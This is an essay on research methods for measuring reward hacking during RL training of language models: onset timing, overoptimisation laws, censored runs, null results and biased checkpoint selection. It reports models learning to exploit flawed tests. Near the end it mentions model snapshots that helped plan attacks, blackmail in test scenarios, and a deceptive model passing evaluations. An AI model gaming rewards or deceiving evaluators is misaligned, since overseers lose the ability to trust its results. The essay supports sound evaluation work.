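Khalifa and colleagues observed this kind of growth in Countdown-Code. When they applied RL directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 example solutions, of which roughly 1.2% contained hacks. These models still began RL with hack rates near zero, so a test at that point would have found almost no hacking. Several of them learned the exploit within 100 steps, and the worst model's hack rate ended above 96%.

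A further experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks between 5% and 20%. All versions of Llama 3.2 3B ended with hack rates around 80%, and the share of hacks affected only how soon they reached that level. With Qwen2.5 3B, the difference between versions lasted, and the 5% version levelled off at about 19%. Someone who trained the Llama model only briefly would have concluded that cleaner data reduces hacking, when it only delays it. The same mistake can happen with any mitigation, because prevention and delay produce the same results if training stops before hacking rises.

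The current hack rate is also a poor predictor of later hacking. Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what exploit the solution used. They scored each checkpoint by the share of solutions for which its answers showed a grasp of all three points. The score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before *sustained onset*, which they define as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5%, the average hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores.

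The 0.35 threshold describes these runs, so the 40-step warning may not carry over to another environment. The researchers also compared 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent observations. In another experiment, they switched the model's reward to the complete tests at step 180, when it was hacking 40% of the time, and the hack rate fell to 3%. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and the rate was back at 25% within 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164. Two models that both hack 3% of the time can therefore need very different amounts of training before hacking becomes widespread.

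### Overoptimisation

Training can also go wrong without any distinct exploit. A reward model is trained to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions are imperfect. Training a policy against it improves the answers at first, but eventually the policy earns more reward mostly because of the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

The classic measurement is from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies from the GPT-3 series trained against the smaller models. The researchers measured how far each policy had moved from its starting model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs.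 With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward gained during RL followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants fitted to the data. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd}=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^{*})=\beta d^{*}$$

The gain returns to zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta$, which is at $e$, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak. In their runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On this curve, then, a policy trained for 2.7 times as long as the best one would be no better than the starting model. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the curve gives:

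| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

A pilot that stops at a divergence of 5 shows a healthy and growing gain, but that one measurement doesn't show where the peak is.

Later work supports the general pattern but not one universal formula. Gao and colleagues noted that their equation probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the equation to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The equation described their win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The two curves can peak at different values of $d$, so a safe stopping point predicted from early data may depend on which curve is used.

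The amount of preference data matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons within a divergence budget $K$:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and $q$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, extra divergence cannot raise the ceiling, and doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, while a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The difference between the two fits was clearer for larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues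 tested the law by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, so it still needs to be tested on policies trained by RL.

Not every imperfect reward makes true reward rise and then fall. A proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In *MEND* (2026), a study of RL for image generators, the outcome depended heavily on which reward was used. Training for 200 updates on a predictor of aesthetic ratings raised the predictor's score from 5.2 to 9.7, while every other measure of quality collapsed. Training just as long with the same method on a different preference model kept producing small gains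 on most of the other measures.

Language models show similar declines. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. With crude rubrics, quality peaked early and dropped quickly in healthcare and finance. Better rubrics delayed the decline. Verma describes a model whose training score had reached about 0.50 by step 1,000, while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum answer length did not help, and Verma traced the problem to the shape of the reward.

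Small pilot runs cannot easily replace a long training run. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted the relation between compute and performance in Craftax, a survival game. The best performance at a given amount of compute did not follow a single straight line on logarithmic axes throughout training, and the paper argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. It measured performance rather than safety, but there is little reason to expect hack rates to extrapolate more smoothly.

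### When hacking starts

If the result is a curve, the onset step is a convenient summary of it. Deng and colleagues define onset as a hack rate of 50%, and they built SimHack to predict this step before an expensive run begins. Their 325 runs took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours in total and cover 33 recipes, two sizes of the Qwen3 model (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and two loopholes. One loophole lets the model write its own test function, and the other lets it memorise the examples printed in the problem.

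Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. The timing of onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied between runs of the same recipe.

The simulator replaces the neural network with stored probabilities that the model solves each problem, hacks it or does something else. It draws simulated rollouts from those probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from real runs. A hack on one problem can raise the probability of hacking on others. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of one recipe with the small model and used it to predict the results of eight recipes with the larger model.

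The comparison used ten real runs of each target recipe. These were repeatedly split into two groups of five, and the median onset in one group was used to predict the median onset in the other. The simulator made its own prediction from 100 simulated runs. On average, the predictions from five real runs were off by 23.5% and the simulator's were off by 11.3%. For the recipe that saved the most hackable problems until last, the predictions from real runs were off by 44.5%. The simulator also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

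The simulator can beat real runs of the same recipe because it adds little sampling noise of its own. Both are scored against the median of five runs, which is itself noisy. The real runs' 23.5% is the gap between two such medians, so it includes the noise of both groups and overstates how far five runs are likely to be from the recipe's true median. The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most for safety. In predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking, its average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the real runs.

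The method still has practical value. Fitting the simulator took about 133 processor-hours of training runs, while a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four problem orderings, and in real training the hack began 96.6% later on average with these than with four standard orderings. However, the simulator needs runs that use the same pool of problems and already show the hack, so it cannot forecast an exploit that nobody has seen.

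### Runs that never reach the threshold

A run that ends at step 400 without reaching the threshold has no observed onset. We know only that its onset, if it has one, comes after step 400. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*.

When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues set its onset to the last training step. This leaves the median unchanged as long as more than half the runs reach onset before the end. If most runs never do, the median is the length of the experiment. That may explain why the simulator and the real runs both had errors of exactly zero in the recipe with the lowest learning rate, as they would if nearly every run, real or simulated, had been assigned the same final step. One of the simulator's eight successes may therefore be a correct prediction that most runs would not reach onset before training ended. Without this recipe, the simulator still has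 the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

A survival curve handles censored runs without inventing an onset for them. The usual version, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies together the share of runs that get past each observed onset:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{k_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of runs that reach onset at step $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still running and below the threshold just before that step. Suppose researchers start six runs with a budget of 400 steps. Three reach onset, at steps 120, 180 and 260. One crashes at step 200 without reaching it, and two complete all 400 steps below the threshold.

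| Step | Runs still at risk | Reach onset | Estimated share still below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 180 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 260 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

The crashed run counts as evidence up to step 200 and is excluded after that. The estimated median onset is step 260, where the curve first falls below 50%. There is no estimate beyond step 400.

Setting each missing onset to its run's last step gives a plausible mean of 260, but that figure depends on the training budget. If the two runs that finished had continued to step 800 without hacking, the mean would rise to 393, although no model had behaved differently. The survival curve up to step 400 would not change. Leaving out the three censored runs gives a mean of 187 and discards all the evidence that some runs stay below the threshold.

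The estimate relies on runs stopping for reasons unrelated to hacking. If the researchers stop a run because its reward looks suspicious, they remove the runs that were about to reach onset, and the curve understates the risk of hacking. They should also report the threshold for onset and how often they evaluated, because requiring hacking in half of the rollouts at one step, as Deng and colleagues do, gives a different onset from requiring it in a quarter at two evaluations in a row.

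### Short experiments that found no hacking

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a null result from a small training budget. MONA is a training method that shortens the agent's planning horizon and leaves longer-term judgement to an overseer's approval. Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In data released with the original MONA work, agents trained with ordinary RL hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes. Agents trained using MONA with exact approval never did, and they completed the intended task 99.9% of the time.

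Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers that learned it from examples. These runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. None returned to heavy hacking, and the best one, after 1,536 steps, showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An episode can last 50 steps, so if the budget counts individual moves, that agent may have had as few as 31 attempts at the task.

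The data are consistent with learned approval being safe, but also with the agent being too poorly trained to hack, or with hacking that would have started later. The 91.5% figure doesn't distinguish these explanations, because it comes from ordinary RL at the full budget. If an agent trained with ordinary RL also doesn't hack within 1,536 steps, the absence of hacking under learned approval is uninformative. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, that longer training could bring hacking back, and that most configurations had a single seed.

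A second, more informative null result comes from the LessWrong post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, which describes seven attempts to make a small language model hack a flawed reward in the word game Wordle. The model received reward for coloured tiles, which indicate correct letters, and in some versions it received more for longer games. None of the attempts ended with a hacking policy, even after the author removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

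Lack of skill cannot explain this. Two of the trained models solved 66.5% and 68% of their games, compared with 57.5% for the starting model. The author also measured how much more reward a model gained by exploiting the reward than by playing well. The difference was only 0.03 to 0.04 in the early attempts, which gave the models little to learn from, and about 1.2 in a later version. Before training on that version, the author checked that longer games in the starting model's own samples already earned more reward, so the signal was available.

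In the first attempt with this larger advantage, the model began to make its games longer. Around groups 60 to 80, with eight games per group, the average length rose to 5.38 and then 6.00 turns. By group 100 it was back to 3.75, and the final model did not count as hacking. Some of this swing may be noise, because all eight games in a group use the same secret word and a hard word makes them all longer. An evaluation of the final model alone would have missed the temporary rise. Hacking was hard to produce in this set-up at this budget with one seed per attempt, but 100 groups is only 800 games, and the behaviour might have returned and stayed in a longer run.

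The author then trained models to imitate a scripted player that exploited the reward, and the evaluation did identify several of them as hackers. These models are a positive control for the measurement but not for the training, because they do not show that RL could have produced hacking in 800 games. One of these models also failed to replicate. Its measured loss in true performance was 0.051 in the first run, but two repeats gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002.

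### What makes a null result informative

The most useful addition is a positive control, which in this case is an untreated arm that hacks within the same budget. If the untreated arm never hacks, the researchers can train longer or make the exploit easier to find. Without an untreated arm that hacks, they can report only that no hacking appeared within the stated number of rollouts.

Planting examples of the hack before RL, as Khalifa and colleagues did, takes little compute and produces an untreated arm that hacks. It also changes what the experiment tests, because the model no longer has to discover the exploit. A mitigation that works by making discovery less likely will look useless in such a test, even if it would work well on a model without the planted examples.

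Researchers should also compare the arms at similar levels of task competence, because a treated model that hacks less may simply have learned less. One option is to plot the hack rate against the share of tasks solved honestly and compare the arms where that share is equal. The plot also needs to show the order of the checkpoints, because a model can have the same honest success rate at two points in training. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, true performance rose, peaked and then collapsed, so a model that solves 30% of its problems honestly could be improving or well into hacking.

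Results at several training budgets help show whether a problem was prevented or only delayed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared six conditions in code training that differed in how thoroughly the tests covered each program. At step 400, programs from all six conditions gave wrong answers or exceeded resource limits at similar rates. By step 3,600 the rates clearly differed, in order of test coverage, and at step 6,400 the gaps were wider. A study that ended at step 400 would have reported that test coverage made no difference. Measurements at one, three and ten times the planned budget would catch many such changes. Where that takes too much compute, one long run per condition is still worthwhile alongside several shorter ones, because it can reveal effects that appear late.

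### Equal steps, equal compute and equal KL

A comparison "at the same budget" can mean the same number of training steps or the same number of rollouts, among other things, and these can favour different methods. In the runs by Deng and colleagues, one training step contained from 128 to 1,024 rollouts, and more rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier. Suppose recipe A uses 256 rollouts per step and starts hacking at step 200, while recipe B uses 1,024 and starts at step 120. B starts at an earlier step, but after about 123,000 rollouts, compared with about 51,000 for A. The number of rollouts is closer to what most users pay for, although long rollouts take more compute than short ones.

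Comparing models at equal KL divergence can also reverse a result, although it seems fairer because the models have moved equally far from where they started. Gao and colleagues varied a penalty on divergence and found that it acted like early stopping. At a given step, the penalised model had moved less and could therefore look safer, but at the same divergence its true reward was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. They also compared RL with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. RL diverged far more for the same amount of optimisation, so they advise against using KL to compare the two.

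A small example from Wahi shows why distance is an unreliable measure of risk. A model chooses among three equally worthless answers, and a faulty scorer gives the second a reward of 1. The starting model picks each answer a third of the time. One new policy chooses the first answer 70% of the time and the others 15% each, a divergence of 0.280 from the starting model. Another raises the second answer to 40% and lowers the third to 27%, a divergence of 0.013. The second policy has moved about a twentieth as far, but it receives the undeserved reward 40% of the time, compared with 15% for the first policy.

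*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports a similar result during training. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the divergence stayed below 0.01. A seemingly strict divergence limit of 0.01 would therefore have allowed this early drop. A drop of 14 questions is noisy, but accuracy after the full run was 43 points lower on a larger set of 320 questions.

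The right way to compare methods depends on the decision. Comparing them at equal compute suits a team deciding what to train, while comparing them at equal task performance suits a team choosing between two finished models. If a method looks safer in only one of these comparisons, researchers should name that comparison in the claim.

### The budget at test time

A finished model also has a budget of tokens, tool calls and repeated attempts when people use it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as the result for that budget and as a lower bound on what the model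 can do. The playbook covers capabilities and safeguards but leaves open how evaluators should test a model's tendency to misbehave.

A model that hacks in 0.1% of single attempts has a 63% chance of hacking at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Selection can also make hacks more common in the output. If a system samples 64 answers from this model and returns the one with the highest score, and if a hack outscores every honest answer, the user receives a hack in 6.2% of cases. A hack rate measured on single attempts therefore does not apply to a system with selection, even though the model's weights are the same.

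OpenAI suggests that evaluators report the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the running time, the cost and, where possible, the expected cost per success. A report of a hack rate also needs to state how many answers the system generates for each one it returns, and the rule for choosing among them.

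## What happens when the reported checkpoint is chosen after the results are seen

A training run can produce dozens of saved checkpoints, and a paper usually reports the hack rate of one. The *selection rule* is the procedure for choosing that checkpoint. If researchers test every checkpoint and report the lowest hack rate, that number will usually be too low, even if they ran every test correctly.

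### The lowest of ten readings

Suppose a run has ten checkpoints, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and researchers test each one on 200 independent rollouts. They should see about ten failures per checkpoint, but the counts vary by chance. The standard error of each measured rate is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{200}}\approx 0.0154$$

or 1.54 percentage points. The ten checkpoints are equally good, but one of them will have the lowest reading, and that reading is almost certain to be below 5%.

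To find out how far below, write the reading for checkpoint $k$ as $p+sz_k$, where $p$ is the true rate and $z_k$ is roughly a draw from the standard normal distribution. That distribution is symmetric, so the lowest of $K$ draws lies on average as far below zero as the highest lies above it. The highest draw is below $z$ only if all $K$ draws are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\phi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, and averaging over that density gives

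$$m_K=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,K\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{K-1}\,dz,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{lowest reading}]\approx p-m_K\,s$$

For ten checkpoints, $m_K$ is also about 1.54, so the lowest reading should be near $5-1.54\times1.54$, or 2.6%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of failures gives 2.8%, so the reported rate would be little more than half the true rate of 5%.

| Checkpoints tested | $m_K$ | Expected lowest reading, 200 rollouts each | Expected lowest reading, 1,000 rollouts each |
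|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1% | 3.7% |

Error bars give little protection against this. With 200 rollouts, the usual 95% interval around the lowest of the ten readings lies entirely below 5% in about 47% of such experiments, compared with about 6% for a single checkpoint chosen in advance.

Statisticians call this bias the *winner's curse*. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study it in randomised experiments where a company tries several versions of a product and launches the one with the best result. They explain it with Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several noisy averages is at least as large as the maximum of their true values. The argument doesn't require a normal distribution, and it also applies to minimums, with the inequality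 reversed.

### Similar checkpoints and real differences

Ten checkpoints from one run can offer ten separate chances of a lucky reading, depending on how researchers test them. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and therefore similar true failure rates. But if researchers test each checkpoint with its own randomly drawn tasks and rollouts, the errors in the readings are still independent, so choosing the best reading introduces the full bias.

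The bias shrinks if all the checkpoints are tested on the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks then lowers all the readings together and doesn't affect which one is lowest. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias becomes $m_K s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected lowest reading in the example is 3.3%. The shared part of the error can still make all ten readings too high or too low.

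Real differences between checkpoints also change the result, because the lowest reading is then partly deserved. Let the true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If both this variation and the measurement error are roughly normal,

$$\text{bias}\approx m_K\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}$$

Suppose true rates vary between checkpoints as much as measurement noise does, so that $\tau = s = 1.54$ points. The lowest of ten readings is then about 1.6% on average, but the checkpoint that produced it has a true rate of about 3.3%. Choosing that checkpoint is sensible because its true rate is 1.7 points below the average, but the reported rate is only about half the true one. The lowest true rate among the ten is about 2.6%, and the researchers usually miss the checkpoint that has it.

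Berman and colleagues distinguish the reading's error about the chosen option from its error about the best option available. These errors differ by the *regret*, the loss from not choosing the best option. A user of the selected checkpoint needs an accurate rate for that checkpoint. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected reading worked best when the options differed greatly, because the best one was usually chosen for its actual performance rather than by chance. When the options were similar, *cross-fitting* reduced the bias most. This method uses one half of the data to choose and the other half to estimate, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates.

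### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

A paper that reports "the best checkpoint" may mean several different things.

| Rule | Checkpoint reported | Effect on the reported hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last | The final one | No selection bias, and any late collapse counts |
| Best by reward | The one with the highest proxy reward | May favour the checkpoint that hacks most |
| Best by safety score | The one with the fewest measured failures | Too low on average, and may favour a model that has learned little |
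| Best per benchmark | A different one for each test | The results may describe no single model |
| Fixed common budget | The one at the same step in every arm | No selection bias if researchers fix the step in advance |

Different rules for choosing a checkpoint can lead to opposite conclusions even without measurement noise. In Beigi and colleagues' coding run, honest performance peaked near step 100, and the hack rate later rose to about 65%. The checkpoint with the highest flawed training reward would probably be a late one with a high hack rate. The checkpoint that scores best on the complete tests would be near step 100, and the one with the lowest hack rate might be the untrained model.

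Researchers have good reason to select a checkpoint, because the last one can be much worse than an earlier one. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots and other controllers on seven tasks with 30 seeds each. They compared the last policy, the policy with the best recent training episodes and the policy with the best score on separate validation episodes. They estimated each policy's true performance from 500 starting states not used in the selection.

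The policy chosen on validation episodes was better than either alternative in about 66% of comparisons. Its advantage over the last policy grew with the size of the late decline, and when the decline was severe, it was better in every comparison that wasn't a tie. Choosing by training episodes did little better than taking the last policy, perhaps because those episodes mix data from several successive policies and the algorithm has already used them to update the policy. The last policy was good enough where performance hardly declined.

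Echevarrieta and colleagues used five episodes per validation and limited validation to about 20% of the computation used for training. They chose these settings because they gave the most accurate selections in the same experiments, so the results may slightly overstate how well the validation rule works. They measured reward and used a single algorithm. The study supports selecting a checkpoint for performance, but a claim that the selected checkpoint has a low hack rate would still need a separate test.

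### One experiment under three rules

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter in language-model training. The paper proposes belief-shift branching, a way to give a model more detailed feedback on its reasoning. During training, the model's solution branches at the intermediate step where its expected answer changes most, and comparing the branches shows whether that step helped. The experiments test two versions of the method and two baselines on each of three models in both mathematics and programming, for a total of 24 arms.

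The researchers tested each arm every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average across the benchmarks. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint biases the reported score upwards, so they recomputed the results for every arm under two other rules. The first takes the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, so a single row of results can combine scores from three different models. The second takes the checkpoint at a fixed training budget that is the same for every arm.

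Choosing the checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average score by 0.52 points over the reported rule. Compared with the fixed budget, it raised the average by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new method, so selection did not create the method's lead. Under all three rules, one of the belief-shift versions had the best mathematics average on each model.

Several closer rankings changed between the reported rule and the fixed budget. On the OLMo model in mathematics, one belief-shift version led the other by 23.3 to 22.2 under the reported rule, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed budget. In programming on the Qwen model, a belief-shift version led under the reported rule and a baseline led at the fixed budget, with all four arms within 0.8 points. Second place in Qwen mathematics also changed, as did second and third place in programming on the Nemotron model.

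If the researchers had chosen the best checkpoint for each benchmark in their own arms but used the fixed budget for the baselines, they would have added about 1.7 points to the method's apparent advantage without changing any model. That is large compared with the method's 2.6-point lead over the strongest baseline in OLMo mathematics.

Even when the same rule selects the checkpoint for every arm, arms that train for longer have more chances at a high score. In OLMo mathematics, one baseline ran for 460 steps and one belief-shift arm for 340. With a test every 20 steps, the baseline had about 23 chances and the belief-shift arm had 17. In OLMo programming, a belief-shift arm ran longest. Cutting every arm to 440 steps reduced that arm's score from 34.9 to 33.1, compared with 31.5 for the next best. Researchers who track hack rates during training could do the same recalculation from their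 logs, without further training.

### Separating selection from evaluation

The two alternative rules show whether a ranking is stable. To find out how much of the selected checkpoint's score is luck, researchers need data that was not used to select it.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this in 75 completed fine-tuning runs, most of them on mathematics. For each run, they split the evaluation questions into random halves 200 times, each time choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half and comparing it with the last checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used for selection. It won by only 0.05 points on the other half, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.34, so almost all of the apparent improvement was luck with the particular questions used for selection.

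Using a separate validation set didn't produce a clear improvement either. When Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint by accuracy on about 310 validation examples, the gain over the last checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing with 310 examples instead of 32 improved the result by 0.32 points. Choosing by the lowest validation loss, a measure of how well the model predicts the reference answers, gave a checkpoint 0.7 points worse than the last. They then trained 12 new models on common-sense questions, using a protocol set in advance, and found the same pattern.

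These results are compatible with those from the simulated robots. The best and worst checkpoints in a fine-tuning run typically differed by 3.5 points, and some of that was noise, whereas the robots' performance could collapse. Hack rates can follow either pattern. While hacking is spreading during a run, checkpoints differ so much that even a small test can distinguish them. Once the rate has settled, which checkpoint scores lowest is mostly due to chance.

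Small tests make selection especially unreliable. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma advises never choosing a checkpoint on a 36-item test, where the margin of error is 16.3 points if the true score is 50%. If ten checkpoints all had a true score of 50%, the highest-scoring one would get about 63% on such a test. With 500 items per dataset, Verma's standard for checkpoint selection, it would get about 53%.

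Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, give a good example of a fixed selection protocol. They trained language models to understand implied meanings, such as an indirect request, and saved a checkpoint after every update. To choose among the checkpoints, they generated new questions, drew 100 for each of six categories and removed any that matched the training data. None of the questions came from the benchmarks in the results. Every checkpoint of a given model answered the same questions once, with no randomness in the sampling. They then selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, taking the later one if there was an exact tie.

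The protocol used the same judge to score the selection questions and to provide the training reward, a weakness that matters more for safety. The judge agreed with human labels in 80% of reviewed cases. If a model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, the selection rule would favour the checkpoint that exploited them best. A separate benchmark could reveal the problem, as long as its scoring didn't share those mistakes.

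A fixed rule for choosing checkpoints also doesn't determine which run a paper presents. In their main results, Park and colleagues report a gain of 5.5 points, averaged across three benchmarks, for their 14-billion-parameter model. Their average over three independent runs implies a gain of about 4.9. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the three-run figure is the better estimate for someone who plans to repeat the training.

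Choosing a checkpoint on the same data used to evaluate it doesn't always produce a large bias. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes models trained to report their own hidden behaviours. The researchers had one set of 100 prompts for both selection and evaluation, so they repeated the selection on 200 random halves of the prompts and scored each chosen checkpoint on the other half. The held-out scores matched the reported ones. In six of seven settings, the checkpoint chosen most often was the one in the main results. Such agreement is likely when one checkpoint is clearly better than the rest.

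### Dropped runs and settings tuned for one arm

Researchers can select among runs as well as checkpoints. In the earlier example of three runs with hack rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, discarding the third as "unstable" would lower the average from 9% to 3.5%.

Some exclusions are reasonable. Replacing a run lost to a power failure introduces no bias, because the failure has nothing to do with hacking. Replacing a run that collapsed during training can introduce bias, because the mitigation under test may have caused the collapse. One solution is to make restarting part of the recipe, so that the claim is about the hack rate after training with the mitigation and restarting after any collapse. Researchers would have to define a collapse in advance, apply the definition to every arm and report the number of restarts, since anyone using the recipe will need compute for them.

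*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* discloses a change made to one belief-shift arm after a training run failed. That arm needs short extra queries, which on the Nemotron model disrupted the software that generated the rollouts, and the length of the model's answers collapsed within about 60 steps. The researchers moved the queries to a separate copy of the model, in that arm only. An otherwise identical run without the queries did not collapse, which is good evidence that the fault lay in the software. Because the change was disclosed, readers can judge whether the repaired arm is still a fair comparison.

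Tuning only the new method creates a similar problem. Suppose a mitigation has no effect, and hack rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers try ten settings of the mitigation, with one run each, and run the baseline once. On average, the best setting's hack rate will be 7.7 points lower than the baseline's. Rerunning that setting with new seeds would usually expose the error, as it did for a candidate in the Wordle testbed whose effect vanished in two repeats.

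The branching experiments also show how to report a better setting found late. After the main mathematics runs, the researchers found that a longer query raised their OLMo score from 23.3 to 26.8. They reported this separately and left 23.3 in the main table. Putting 26.8 there would have given their method a search that the baselines did not get.

### Demonstrations of danger

Researchers who want to show that a failure is possible have the opposite incentive. In the example with ten equal checkpoints, the highest reading would average about 7.4%, so reporting it would overstate the failure rate.

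Choosing which run to report can exaggerate a result much more than choosing which checkpoint to report. Suppose one run in twenty learns to hack and the others never do. A set of 50 runs then has a 92% chance of including at least one that hacks, and a paper could present alarming transcripts from that run alone. Those transcripts would show that hacking can happen, but estimating how often it happens requires the results of all 50 runs.

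It is reasonable to search for the worst case. Rare failures are hard to study until someone finds one, and a developer may want to know about a dangerous run even if it is unusual. The paper should state how many runs, checkpoints and prompts the researchers tried. If it also gives a failure rate for the selected checkpoint, that rate should come from new rollouts, because the rollouts used to select the checkpoint are likely to include an unusually high number of failures.

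### Selection before release

Developers also choose among checkpoints when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on many *snapshots*, or models saved at different points in training. Some snapshots had received safety training, some had not, and others were candidates for release. Anthropic generally ran every dangerous-capability test on each snapshot.

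Different snapshots did best in different areas. Anthropic gave the scores from all the snapshots to the people deciding which safeguards the models needed, so a high score from an early snapshot counted even if the final model did worse. Selecting high scores in this way is cautious because it tends to overstate what the released model can do. Unless otherwise stated, the results in the card are for the final model.

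In tests of harmful behaviour, by contrast, Anthropic's specialists passed their findings to the team still training the models, so that it could improve later versions. Anthropic reported that early versions sometimes agreed to help plan terrorist attacks when given certain instructions, and that several rounds of further training had largely resolved such problems.

A critic argued in 2025 that this process makes a passing result weak evidence of alignment. If a developer adjusts a model until it passes a set of tests and then releases it, the released model is bound to pass. It may have learned to behave well only in the kinds of situations tested, and may fail in similar ones that nobody tried. A deceptive model that recognised the tests would pass too. The critic asked whether the published results would have looked any different if the model had been misaligned.

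Repeated testing weakens the evidence that a pass provides. Suppose a safe model passes the tests 95% of the time and an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. A safe model is then 19 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass on a single attempt. Now suppose the developer can revise and retest the model up to 20 times, and that the revisions change the test results at random without fixing the underlying problem. An unsafe model will pass at least once with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely to do so as an unsafe one. If the revisions do fix the problem, a pass is stronger evidence than this, but readers can't tell from the pass alone which kind of revision took place.

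Members of the assessment team replied that this described their work poorly. They said they had relied mainly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and much less on a fixed set of tests. They had made little attempt to fix some problems. For example, they did not train directly against the model's tendency to blackmail people in test scenarios, because they did not understand its cause and thought narrow training would only hide it. They also said the assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. The main argument for release was that the model lacked the capability to cause a catastrophe and had added safeguards against misuse.

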